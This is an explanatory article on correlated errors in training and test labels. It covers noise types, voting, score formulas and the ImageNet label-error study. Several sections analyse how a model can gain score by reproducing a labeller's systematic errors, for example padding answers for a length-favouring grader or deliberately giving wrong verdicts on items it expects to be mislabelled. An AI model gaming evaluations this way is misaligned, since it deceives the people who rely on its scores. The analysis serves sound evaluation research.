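# Exploitable Correlated Errors in Reference Labels

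## What are reference labels, and why do their errors follow patterns?

A reference label is the answer or grade with which developers compare an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output, either to train the system or to test it. An email provider trains its spam filter on messages that users have marked as "spam" or "not spam", and adjusts the filter until its verdicts agree with the users' marks. A researcher tests how much medicine a language model has learned by giving it a multiple-choice exam and counting how often its choices match the answer key. The users' marks and the answer key are both reference labels. The labeller is the person, program or other model that produced them.

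Labellers make mistakes. For example, users mark newsletters they signed up for as spam, and answer keys contain errors. When the mistakes follow a pattern, a model can raise its score by reproducing the pattern without getting better at the task. It therefore helps to distinguish two measures. Given-label accuracy is agreement with the reference labels, including their mistakes. True accuracy is agreement with the correct answers, which researchers estimate from carefully corrected labels.

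A score also means little without the naive baseline, which is the score of a rule that ignores the task. In natural language inference, for example, a standard test is to read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,933 such labels from four annotators, and 977 of them were "neutral". A rule that always answers "neutral" would match 50.5% of those labels.

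### Random, class-conditional and systematic error

Imagine a grader who marks answers as correct or incorrect and has a weakness for long ones. Write $x$ for what the grader sees (the question and the answer), $y$ for the true verdict and $\tilde y$ for the verdict the grader gives. The grader's error rate is then a function of the input:

$$\eta(x) = P(\tilde y \neq y \mid x)$$

The types of error differ in what $\eta$ depends on.

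A random error, such as a slip of the grader's pen, is a wrong label whose occurrence does not depend on the input or output once the true answer is fixed. In the simplest version, with $K$ possible labels, the labeller gives the right one with probability $1-\delta$ and each wrong one with probability $\delta/(K-1)$, so $\eta(x)=\delta$ for every $x$. Statistical methods often assume something close to this. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states the assumption for people who code texts: their mistakes come from inattention, are unrelated to the content, and are independent of other coders' mistakes. The assumption is more believable when the coding rules settle almost every case.

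A class-conditional error has a probability that depends only on the true class. For example, a lenient grader might pass every correct answer and also pass each wrong answer with probability 0.2, whatever its content. The probabilities $T_{ij} = P(\tilde y = j \mid y = i)$ of assigning label $j$ to an item of true class $i$ describe such a labeller completely. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar case. The researchers tested an annotator on 30 image labels whose correctness they already knew, and the annotator reached a decision on 29. The annotator rejected none of the correct labels but accepted 29% of the wrong ones. These rates can be used to correct an audit. If the annotator catches 71% of wrong labels and flags 20% of a dataset, the true share of wrong labels is about $0.20/0.71$, or 28%. The correction works only if the annotator is as lenient on the dataset as on the 30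 test labels, which are too few to show whether the leniency varies from image to image.

An error is systematic when its probability depends on features of the input or of the answer under review. The error rate $\eta(x)$ then varies even among answers with the same true verdict, so a table indexed by class can't fully describe $P(\tilde y \mid x, y)$. Machine-learning researchers usually call this "instance-dependent label noise". The grader that favors long answers is an example.

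The overall error rate does not show these differences. Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect answers are long. The three graders below are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Answer | Random error | Class-conditional error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct, long | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong, short | 10% | 20% | 0% |
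| Wrong, long | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| All answers | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A model can exploit only the grader in the last column, where padding a wrong answer raises its chance of passing from 0% to 40%. An exploitable error is a systematic error that a model can predict or trigger to raise its score without being right. Some systematic errors are not exploitable. For example, if a grader is careless on Friday afternoons, the model cannot use that pattern without information about the time of grading.

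### Where the patterns come from

Difficulty is the most obvious source of patterned errors. Hard items attract more mistakes than easy ones, and the mistakes tend to go in a particular direction. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, degraded images step by step and observed how the labels changed. As the contrast of a dog photograph falls, the fur and snout disappear and leave a silhouette that could belong to a cat. Specks of noise close the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. The labellers were image classifiers, but a person would face the same loss of visible evidence. Text can be ambiguous too, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk".

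People also share shortcuts. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) adopts a list from survey research: people save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb, trust sources they like, and expect a system's output to follow some logic. Two graders who each have two hundred essays to mark may both come to treat length as a sign of knowledge. Chew and colleagues suggest that two annotators in natural language inference may agree because both give too much weight to words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

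The design of a labelling task can push answers in a particular direction. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 annotators label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each to one of five screen layouts. The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 26.8% to 33.5% across layouts, and the share marked as offensive ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%. Both shares were lowest when the two questions appeared on one screen, a layout that needs fewer clicks and that the researchers suspect is the most common in practice. Written instructions can have a similar effect. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the sample items in the instructions for 14 datasets and found that, on average, 72.7% of a dataset's sample items shared one dominant word pattern, short enough for crowdworkers to notice and copy.

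Automatic labelling almost inevitably makes regular mistakes, because a program that applies a rule is wrong wherever the rule is wrong. A filter that treats every message containing "free" as spam will mislabel every legitimate message that contains the word. Models that write labels have their own tendencies, and human review removes only some of the resulting mistakes. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI-suggested readings of emissions figures from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a mistake were more likely to let wrong suggestions through, while those who were sceptical of AI caught more of them. The researchers cite earlier work in which the errors that survived such a review were more systematic than those of people labelling unaided. They also warn that agreement between reviewers overstates quality when they all saw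 the same suggestion.

### Why a majority vote can keep a mistake

The usual remedy for unreliable labellers is to hire several and take a majority vote. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) gives the standard justification, a theoretical result that the error rate falls exponentially as workers are added. The result holds for reasonably reliable workers who err independently. In a yes-or-no task, voting makes an error less likely where $\eta(x)$ is below one half and more likely where it is above. For example, if each grader passes a long wrong answer with probability 0.4, a majority of nine independent graders passes it with probability 0.27. If each passes it with probability 0.6, the majority does so with probability 0.73.

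Better statistical methods can correct some of these errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated annotators whose errors depended on the true class. With three labels per item, majority voting scored 0.794, while the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates a separate error rate for each annotator and class, scored 0.881. But Dawid–Skene still assumes that annotators' labels are independent given the true class. If all the annotators share a preference for length, the method treats the resulting agreement as evidence that their label is correct.

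Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, model how shared bias affects an observer who repeatedly asks reviewers to pass or fail an existing label. Let $w$ be the strength of a reviewer's honest judgement and $d$ the push from a bias such as a preference for length. The log-odds of a pass are $w$ for a correct label with no bias at work, and $-w+d$ for a wrong label that the bias favours. An observer who assumes the reviews are independent adds $w$ to the log-odds that the label is correct after each pass, and subtracts $w$ after each fail. If $d>w$, the wrong label passes more often than it fails, so as reviews accumulate the observer becomes almost certain that it is correct.

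The two log-odds are equal when $d=2w$. If $w=1$, a reviewer then passes the correct label and the favoured wrong label 73% of the time each, and it is impossible to distinguish them by collecting more reviews. Yang and colleagues show that asking for a fresh label instead of another review can distinguish them, provided the bias affects labelling and reviewing to different degrees.

### Early evidence from human labels

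Until the early 2020s, it was an open question whether real human errors depend on the input, because most research on faulty labels had flipped correct ones artificially. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as truck, deer and frog. Three workers labelled each image. Measured against the official labels, the three sets of labels had error rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%, and the majority label had an error rate of 9.03%.

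Those figures are hard to reconcile with independent mistakes. Three independent workers with these error rates would produce a wrong majority label on at most 8.3% of images, and on about 6% if their mistakes fell evenly across the nine wrong classes. All three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images and were all right on 59.79%, so they all picked the same wrong class on roughly 240 images. Independent mistakes spread evenly across the wrong classes would produce only three or four such images. Some of the 240 may be errors in the official labels. Others will come from pairs of classes that people confuse, especially trucks and automobiles, and class-conditional error could account for those.

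Wei and colleagues tested whether workers' labeling errors depended only on an image's true class. They grouped the images of each class into five clusters by visual similarity and calculated how often workers chose each wrong class within each cluster. If only the class mattered, the five profiles would match apart from chance, but they differed visibly. The profiles were nearly identical for a control set of artificial errors with the same overall confusion rates. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human errors depended only on the class, with a p-value of $1.8\times10^{-36}$. That value is probably too small, because the test pooled ten repetitions on altered copies of the same images, but the contrast with the control does not depend on it. The pattern also affected training. An ordinary network trained on the human labels scored 4.35 to 9.00 percentage points lower on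 CIFAR-10 than one trained on labels with artificial errors at the same confusion rates.

Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, approached the matter through simulation. They trained a varied set of image classifiers on correctly labelled data and had them label other images, so that the mistakes (called pseudo-labels, like all labels a model supplies) fell where the classifiers found the images hard. They then compared the results with CIFAR10-H, which holds about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 images. Their yardstick was the mean total variation distance,

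$$d = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - q_i \rVert_1,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two distributions of labels for image $i$. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. At the lowest error rate the pseudo-labels lay 0.180 from the human labels, against 0.196 for class-conditional flips and 0.207 for random ones. The order was the same at higher error rates.

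The advantage is consistent but small, and it depends on an adjustment to the human data. People had erred on only about 4.8% of the CIFAR10-H labels, so the researchers multiplied the human mistakes to match simulated error rates of 13.0%, 21.7% and 52.4%. Islam and colleagues later reported closer matches from degraded images, such as a distance of 0.133 with a light layer of artificial frost. Their distances for the older pseudo-labels are those Gu and colleagues had published, which were measured against the multiplied human mistakes, so part of the improvement may come from a change in what the labels were compared with.

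### Separating the sources

Showing that errors depend on the input leaves open how much comes from the item and how much from the person. Chew and colleagues borrow a model of measurement error from psychology and survey research to divide the two. For annotator $i$, item $j$ and occasion $t$, they write

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label, $\beta_j$ the difficulty of the item, $\rho_i$ the annotator's lasting bias and $\sigma_{ijt}$ situational noise such as tiredness. For categorical labels, the sum determines the probability that the annotator gives the correct label. Another component, relational alignment, accounts for pairs of people who regularly accept or reject each other's reasoning. Voting across different annotators reduces the effect of individual bias and situational noise, but it does not remove errors caused by difficulty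 that misleads everyone.

They tested the model on the natural language inference labels of Weber-Genzel and colleagues, treating the label whose explanations received the most approval as the correct one for each item. Errors varied most between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale), less between annotators (0.30) and least between occasions (0.22). The odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for others. Sentence length and word overlap explained almost none of the variation in errors.

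The evidence is stronger for item difficulty and individual bias than for the other components, and all of it comes from only four annotators. An item counted as ambiguous when annotators accepted more than one label for it, so the ninefold figure partly measures the same disagreement it is meant to explain. The two "occasions" were two ways of scoring a single annotation, so comparing them provides little evidence about tiredness.

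### Error and legitimate disagreement

All of this assumes that each item has one true label, and Chew and colleagues doubt that it does in their data. They allow each annotator a personal truth, $\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, and count as errors only the labels that annotators later rejected. Under that definition, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19) and hardly any between items (0.05). They conclude that the disagreement mostly reflects stable differences in interpretation. Their own diagnostic, which is whether the variation between labellers and between labeller-judge pairs far exceeds the variation between items, is less clear-cut. Those variances were 0.02 and 0.23, against 0.94 for items. People's strictness as judges did vary more than items (1.16).

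Weber-Genzel and colleagues built the dataset to separate mistakes from defensible differences. Annotators gave a reason for every label, and at least a month later judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one item, the premise was that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neutral", because the text gives no upper limit, and later stood by their reasons. One annotator chose "entailment" and another "contradiction", and both later withdrew their reasons. Of the 500 items, 188 (37.6%) contained at least one error, but the sample had been chosen for its disagreements. Removing the errors left an average of 1.5 labels per item.

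When several answers are acceptable, a label is wrong only if it falls outside the acceptable set, and $\eta(x)$ must count only those labels as errors. Voting also becomes more fragile. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) proves that with up to $\ell$ correct labels, a wrong one can come first with as little as $1/(\ell+1)$ of the votes. For example, if ten annotators give three votes to each of two correct answers and four to a wrong one, the wrong answer wins.

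For hate speech, there may be no correct set of labels, and Kern and colleagues chose not to treat any of their five sets as the truth. The problem also arises with plain photographs. CIFAR-100, a companion collection of the same size with a hundred classes instead of ten, includes pictures of a man holding up a flatfish. The official label is "flatfish", but Wei and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly answered "man". A model trained on the workers' labels would lose points under the official labels for answering "man", even though the picture does show a man.

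## How can a model score well by predicting the errors?

On a yes-or-no question, a model agrees with the reference label when both are right or both are wrong, and either kind of agreement adds the same amount to the model's score. If two models are right equally often, the one whose mistakes overlap more with the labeller's therefore scores higher.

### What correlated errors add to a score

Let $a$ be a model's true accuracy and $e$ the share of reference labels that are wrong. Write $R=1$ when the model is right about an item and $R=0$ when it is wrong, and define $L$ in the same way for the label. If the model's mistakes had nothing to do with the labeller's, both would be right on a share $a(1-e)$ of the items and both wrong on a share $(1-a)e$. The covariance measures how far the actual overlap departs from this:

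$$\mathrm{Cov}(R,L)=P(R=1,L=1)-a(1-e).$$

Any excess of items on which both are right brings an equal excess of items on which both are wrong, because $a$ and $e$ stay the same. The covariance therefore enters twice:

$$\text{given-label accuracy}=a(1-e)+(1-a)e+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,L).$$

The term $a(1-e)$ is the credit for correct answers when the label is also correct, and $(1-a)e$ is the credit for wrong answers that match wrong labels by chance. Correlated errors add the last term. It is negative if the model does best on the items that the labeller gets wrong, and the score then understates the model's ability.

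In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated a classifier that was right 80% of the time and scored it on labels that were right 90% of the time. With independent errors, its apparent accuracy was 74%, which is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$. When every label error fell on an item that the classifier also got wrong, its apparent accuracy rose to 90%. The covariance between the classifier's errors and the label errors was then 0.08, and twice that accounts for the 16-point increase.

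Given-label accuracy can exceed true accuracy by at most $e$, the label error rate, because the model and the label can't both be right more often than the model is right, or both wrong more often than the label is wrong. If 2% of a test's labels are wrong, they can raise a model's score by at most two points, but two points can matter a great deal when the models are good. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, consider labels with an error rate of 6%. On those labels, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could show an error rate from 5.5% to 6.5%, and one with a true error rate of 1% could show from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can score better. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) similarly found that rankings of image classifiers on the ImageNet photograph collection were unstable.

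The same spam data let us measure the covariance between two people's errors. Each of 80,476 emails had a carefully checked label and two labels from web users, and each set of user labels was wrong on just under 7% of messages. If the mistakes were independent, both user labels would have been wrong on about 380 messages, or about 460 after allowing for the different error rates on spam and legitimate mail. Both were wrong on 1,467. If we treat one set of user labels as the model's output and the other as the reference labels, the model scores 89.9%, compared with 87.2% if the errors were independent. Some of the shared mistakes may be errors in the checked labels.

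Two models that learned from the same data can share far more errors. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) trained a model to outline the bones and discs of the neck in MRI scans. They scored its outlines of 76 scans twice, using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the reference outline to 1 for a perfect match. The model scored 0.897 against expert outlines, but the same predictions scored 0.973 against the outlines of a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. The spread of scores within patient groups also shrank to about a quarter of its size, so the inflated result looked more precise. The two-class formula doesn't apply directly to Dice scores, but Juni and colleagues give the same explanation, that the two models share systematic errors.

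With more than two possible answers, a shared mistake earns credit only if the model and the labeller choose the same wrong answer. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, derive a version for $c$ classes in which the error rate may vary from input to input but wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes. In the notation used here it is

$$a(1-e)+\frac{(1-a)e}{c-1}+\frac{c}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,L),$$

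which reduces to the earlier formula when $c=2$. If the model and the labeller are drawn to the same wrong option, as with a popular misconception in a multiple-choice exam, they agree more often than this.

### A rule that ignores the task

In a set of 10,000 answers, half are valid and half are long, and length is unrelated to validity, so each of the four combinations has 2,500 answers. A labeller who favours length passes 40% of the invalid long answers and fails 40% of the valid short ones. That produces 1,000 wrong labels in each of those two groups, so 20% of all labels are wrong. The labeller still passes half of the answers, so a model that always answers "valid" scores 50%.

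The rule "long means valid" is right about the valid long answers and the invalid short ones, 5,000 in all, and these are all correctly labelled. It is wrong about the other 5,000, but the labeller makes the same mistake on 2,000 of them. The rule therefore agrees with 7,000 labels and scores 70%, although its true accuracy is 50%. In the formula, the first two terms come to 0.5 and the covariance is $0.5-0.4=0.1$, which adds 20 points. A perfect solver makes no mistakes, so it agrees only with the 8,000 correct labels and scores 80%.

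If 2,000 labels were flipped at random instead, the perfect solver would still score 80%. The length rule would lose 1,000 matches on items it gets right and gain 1,000 on items it gets wrong, so it would stay at 50%.

Beating the majority-class baseline is therefore weak evidence of ability. The length rule beats it by 20 points, two-thirds of the way to the perfect solver's score, yet it can't distinguish a valid answer from an invalid one. A significance test would only show that the 20-point lead isn't luck, which typically moves a guesser's score by about half a point on 10,000 answers. The baseline uses no information about the answers, so any feature that predicts the labels will beat it, including one that predicts only the labeller's mistakes. A fairer baseline would be the best rule that uses only features irrelevant to the task.

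A more sophisticated measure does not solve the problem either. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for guessing, is reputed to be high only when a classifier does well on both classes. Foody simulated a classifier with no skill whose mistakes overlapped as far as possible with those of a labeller who was wrong 30% of the time. Scored against that labeller's labels, it reached an apparent coefficient of 0.65. Random guessing would not have scored this high, because its mistakes would be independent of the labeller's. Like the length rule, the simulated classifier has no skill at the task but errs in the same places as the labeller.

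It is tempting to correct the score for the known rate of label errors. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, assumed a known error rate and a labeller independent of the classifier, and calculated how many flawed test labels are worth one correct label. Under the same assumptions the covariance is zero, and solving the formula for true accuracy gives

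$$a=\frac{s-e}{1-2e},$$

where $s$ is the given-label accuracy. This correctly turns the perfect solver's 80% into 100%. It also turns the length rule's 70% into 83%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected score. Without independence, Lam and Stork could give only an upper and a lower bound.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an imperfect older one. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that truly detects 80% of cases appears to detect 96%, because its results correlate with those of the reference test among patients who have the disease. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tried several correction methods designed for independent errors on simulated tests with correlated results, and all performed poorly.

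### Scoring above a perfect solver

In the example so far, a model can't tell from an answer whether it is among the 40% of its group that the labeller will get wrong. Suppose instead that the labeller passes an invalid long answer exactly when it contains a numbered list, and fails a valid short answer exactly when it contains a spelling mistake. If these features mark 40% of each group, the labels still have 2,000 errors in the same two groups. But a model that knows which answers are valid and how the labeller errs can now give the wrong verdict on those 2,000 answers. It then scores 100% with a true accuracy of 80%, while the perfect solver scores 80%.

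| Model | True accuracy | Score with random flips | Score when nothing marks the errors within each group | Score when lists and spelling mark the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "valid" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Long means valid" | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Perfect solver | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Knows the truth, but errs on the marked answers | 80% | 68% | 76% | 100% |

There are two forms of exploitation. The length rule gains points without any ability at the task. The model in the last row can do the task, but it loses some true accuracy in exchange for a higher score.

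Whether a model can beat the perfect solver depends on the error rate $\eta(x)$ at each input. Assume that the input $x$ settles the true answer. The true answer then matches the label with probability $1-\eta(x)$, and in a two-class task the wrong answer matches it with probability $\eta(x)$. The best predictor of the labels gives the wrong answer only where $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half, and each time it does so it gains $\eta(x)-(1-\eta(x))=2\eta(x)-1$. Its average advantage over the perfect solver is

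$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(2\eta(x)-1,\,0)\big].$$

When nothing marks the errors within each group, $\eta(x)$ is at most 0.4, the advantage is zero, and no model has an expected score above 80%. When lists and spelling mark the errors, $\eta(x)=1$ on a fifth of the answers and the advantage is 20 points. In an intermediate case, where the 2,000 errors all fell in a recognisable third of the answers, at a rate of 60%, the best predictor would beat the perfect solver by 6.7 points.

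Toner and Storkey call label errors class-preserving if the most likely label for every input is still the correct one. They give the counterexample of a dataset in which wolves are labelled "dog" more often than "wolf". Developers normally stop training when accuracy on a validation set stops improving, and Toner and Storkey tested whether a validation set with flawed labels could be used for this. Across ten image datasets and six training objectives, the flawed set did about as well as a clean one in 93% of cases. The results diverged once the error rate was high enough to make a wrong label the most likely one. This is good evidence that many label errors are harmless for deciding when to stop training, though the errors were artificial and the 93% includes cases where the ranges of results merely overlapped.

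The threshold of one half applies to a model that knows the truth. An uncertain model can raise its score by predicting less frequent errors. The labeller discussed earlier passes 40% of invalid long answers. If $p$ is the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is valid, a long answer receives the label "valid" with probability $p+0.4(1-p)$, which exceeds one half whenever $p$ is above $1/6$. For a short answer the probability is $0.6p$, so $p$ must be above $5/6$. To maximise its score, the model should therefore call a long answer valid even when it thinks the answer is probably invalid, and require much more confidence before calling a short one valid. If the model cannot judge validity at all, $p$ is always one half, and this policy becomes the rule "long means valid". The better the model is at the task, the fewer answers fall between the two thresholds and the less it gains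 from using length.

### Why test sets and more data do not expose the pattern

Developers usually check for spurious success with a held-out test set, made up of items kept out of training. This catches memorisation, because a model that memorises a random error in its training data gains nothing on new items, where the error does not recur. But a preference for length does recur if the same labeller supplied the test labels. The length rule then scores 70% on both the training and test items. The matching scores suggest that the model has learned a general pattern, and it has, but the pattern is the labeller's preference for length.

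Toner and Storkey give the example of a labeller who adds a small positive amount to every numerical target. A validation set with the same additions is unlikely to reveal the problem. Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, report that evaluations were misleading when the training and validation labels shared systematic errors. Academic research on flawed labels often avoids this problem by testing on correct labels. Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, reviewed earlier work on training with flawed labels and observed that all of it did this. A developer with only one source of labels doesn't have that option.

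Even the ranking of models may be wrong. Toner and Storkey prove that the highest scorer on flawed labels is guaranteed to be the best model, whatever the data and the models, only if errors are equally likely on every item, equally likely to produce each wrong label, and rare enough that the correct label remains the most likely. They also trained decision trees of increasing depth on data where 42% of labels had moved from one class to a particular other class. The depth that scored best on the flawed labels had a true accuracy 18% below the best available. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) found that when 40% of the evaluation labels were wrong, the scores and ranking of image classifiers depended strongly on how the errors had arisen.

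Having different people label the training and test data helps if the error pattern is specific to individual annotators. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets in which a few crowdworkers had written most of the examples. Models did better when they were told who had written an example, and often did poorly on examples by people absent from the training data. Geva and colleagues recommend using separate annotators for training and testing. Their workers wrote the texts as well as labelling them, so the models may have been exploiting writing habits more than labelling mistakes. New annotators also don't protect against a mistake that most people make. If they too favour long answers, a model that uses the length rule will still score well.

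Collecting more data from the same labeller makes the pattern easier to learn. In the example, 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are labelled "valid". With ten answers of each length, a difference of seven to three could easily be chance, but with a thousand of each, 700 to 300 is unmistakable. Random errors tend to average out as data accumulate, while systematic ones become clearer. In *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026), which studies models that outline structures in heart ultrasound images, systematic errors in the training labels lowered quality more than random ones did.

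*Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) shows that this problem has no general solution. When the error rate may depend on the input, every learning method has, in the worst case, an excess error proportional to the average rate of label errors, and more labels of the same kind don't remove it. This is because the same flawed labels can arise from different sets of correct ones. For example, if a labeller passes every long answer with a numbered list, either all such answers are valid or the labeller is wrong about some of them, and the labels fit both explanations equally well. Deciding between them requires some correct labels or strong assumptions about the errors. In *Label Noise* (2024), the bounds on the excess error depend on how much of the signal in the flawed labels carries over to the correct ones at each input.

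### Label errors and shortcuts

A model can also score well for the wrong reason when every label is right, by relying on a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in a particular dataset. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut. Suppose that all 10,000 labels are correct, and that 70% of the long answers are valid but only 30% of the short ones are. The rule "long means valid" again scores 70%, although it uses only the length of an answer. This time its true accuracy is also 70%, because there are no label errors to reproduce.

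The two cases can't be distinguished from lengths and labels alone, since 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones pass in both. If experts correct the labels, the rule's score falls to 50% where it had been exploiting label errors and stays at 70% where it had been using a shortcut. If the same labeller instead grades new answers whose length is unrelated to their validity, the score stays at 70% where the labeller favours length and falls to 50% where the labels are correct. Fixing the label errors requires better labels, while removing the shortcut requires more varied test items.

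*Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes a classifier that appears to have used a shortcut. Trained on specimens from several studies, it told mutants from controls with 87.2% accuracy and named the altered gene with 84.8% accuracy. It named the wrong gene for 20 specimens, and six of those errors were confusions among three genes of one family. A classifier that recognised only a specimen's study and background strain would be expected to produce the same pattern, though the confusions could also suggest that it had learned features shared by related mutants. Correcting the gene labels would not remove the shortcut, because it can exist even when they are all right.

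Both problems can occur together, particularly when the labeller relies on the same shortcut. If 70% of long answers and 30% of short ones are valid, and the labeller also passes 40% of invalid long answers and fails 40% of valid short ones, the length rule scores 82%. Correcting the labels lowers its score by 12 points, to 70%. Also testing on answers whose length is unrelated to validity lowers it by another 20 points, to 50%.

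## Have benchmarks rewarded models for reproducing label errors?

Scores usually change when researchers correct a benchmark's labels, often because the old labels had marked right answers as wrong. Such errors distort the scores without benefiting any model, so a change in scores isn't enough to show that models exploited the errors. That requires evidence that a model matched the wrong labels more often than it would have if its mistakes were unrelated to the label errors.

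### Ten test sets and 34 image classifiers

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller gave the first large demonstration in 2021. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, they looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets (six of images, three of text and one of audio). An algorithm called confident learning flagged labels to which a trained model gave low probability, and five crowdworkers reviewed each flagged item, or only a sample in the two largest sets. The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the doodles of QuickDraw.

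Researchers normally test ImageNet classifiers on its 50,000 validation photographs, which cover 1,000 classes. The algorithm flagged 5,440 of the photographs. Workers saw each of these with its original label and the flagging model's best guess, and said whether the photograph matched the label, the guess, both or neither. They rejected the original label for 2,916 photographs. For 1,428 of those, a majority chose the model's guess, which became the corrected label.

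Errors in ImageNet's validation labels probably also occur in its training labels, because its makers collected the images by searching the web for each class name and asking crowdworkers whether the results showed that object. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a snake labelled "Saharan horned viper", which they traced to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The snake is a sidewinder, which looks almost identical. If the training images contain the same confusion, a classifier can learn to call sidewinders horned vipers and be marked correct for it.

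Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 pretrained classifiers on the 1,428 photographs, using both the original and the corrected labels. PyTorch and Keras, named in the table, are software libraries that distribute trained models.

| Classifier | Original labels | Rank | Corrected labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large (Keras) | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception (Keras) | 17.7% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
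| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet (PyTorch) | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 (PyTorch) | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

With a thousand classes to choose from, a classifier would rarely match the labeller's wrong answer by chance. ResNet-18 matched it on 93 photographs and NASNet-large on 280. Many wrong labels name a class that looks similar to the correct one, so a classifier can also match them by independently making the same mistake.

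The effect on the whole benchmark was small. NASNet-large's 187 additional matches amount to 0.4 percentage points on 50,000 photographs, and the overall ranking of the 34 classifiers hardly changed after correction. An earlier experiment, reported in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), had a similar result when people re-judged photographs that classifiers had supposedly got wrong. ResNet-18's error rate fell from 31.39% to 17.93% and the larger ResNet-101's from 22.69% to 9.47%, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

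Northcutt and colleagues argue that the reversal matters more where labels are worse. They simulated noisier test sets by randomly removing correctly labelled photographs, and report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 once the mislabelled share rises from 2.9% to 9%. That threshold looks too low. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabelled photographs, so a tie at 9% would mean that ResNet-50 leads by less than one point on the rest. ResNet-101, the next larger network in the family, leads ResNet-18 by 8.7 points on the full validation set, and by the same arithmetic would stay ahead until about 45% of the test set was mislabelled.

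They offer three possible causes for the reversal and leave it to later work to distinguish them. Larger models may have learned more of the mistakes in the training labels. Researchers may have kept the designs and settings that scored best on the validation labels, including the incorrect ones. Or larger models may lose more accuracy when corrected test labels no longer follow the pattern of the training labels.

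### Could the choice of photographs explain the reversal?

Each of the 1,428 photographs was selected because a ResNet-50 predicted a different label from ImageNet's and people accepted the prediction, which favours classifiers that resemble the ResNet-50. Suppose 100 labels are wrong, and the flagging model gives the right answer for 50 of them and a stronger model for 60, with 40 in common. The test contains only the flagging model's 50, so it omits the 20 that only the stronger model gets right. The flagging model therefore scores 100% and the stronger model 80%, although the stronger model is right more often across all 100.

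The study contains evidence that the algorithm missed many mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues, along with an experienced data labeller, carefully reviewed 1,000 photographs that the algorithm had not flagged and found a clear replacement label for 3.2% of them. At that rate, all the unflagged photographs together would contain about 1,400 more correctable mistakes, as many as the test contains. The reviewers also re-judged 934 flagged photographs and upheld the original label on 548, compared with 481 for the crowdworkers. Some of the 280 "wrong" labels that NASNet-large matched were therefore probably right.

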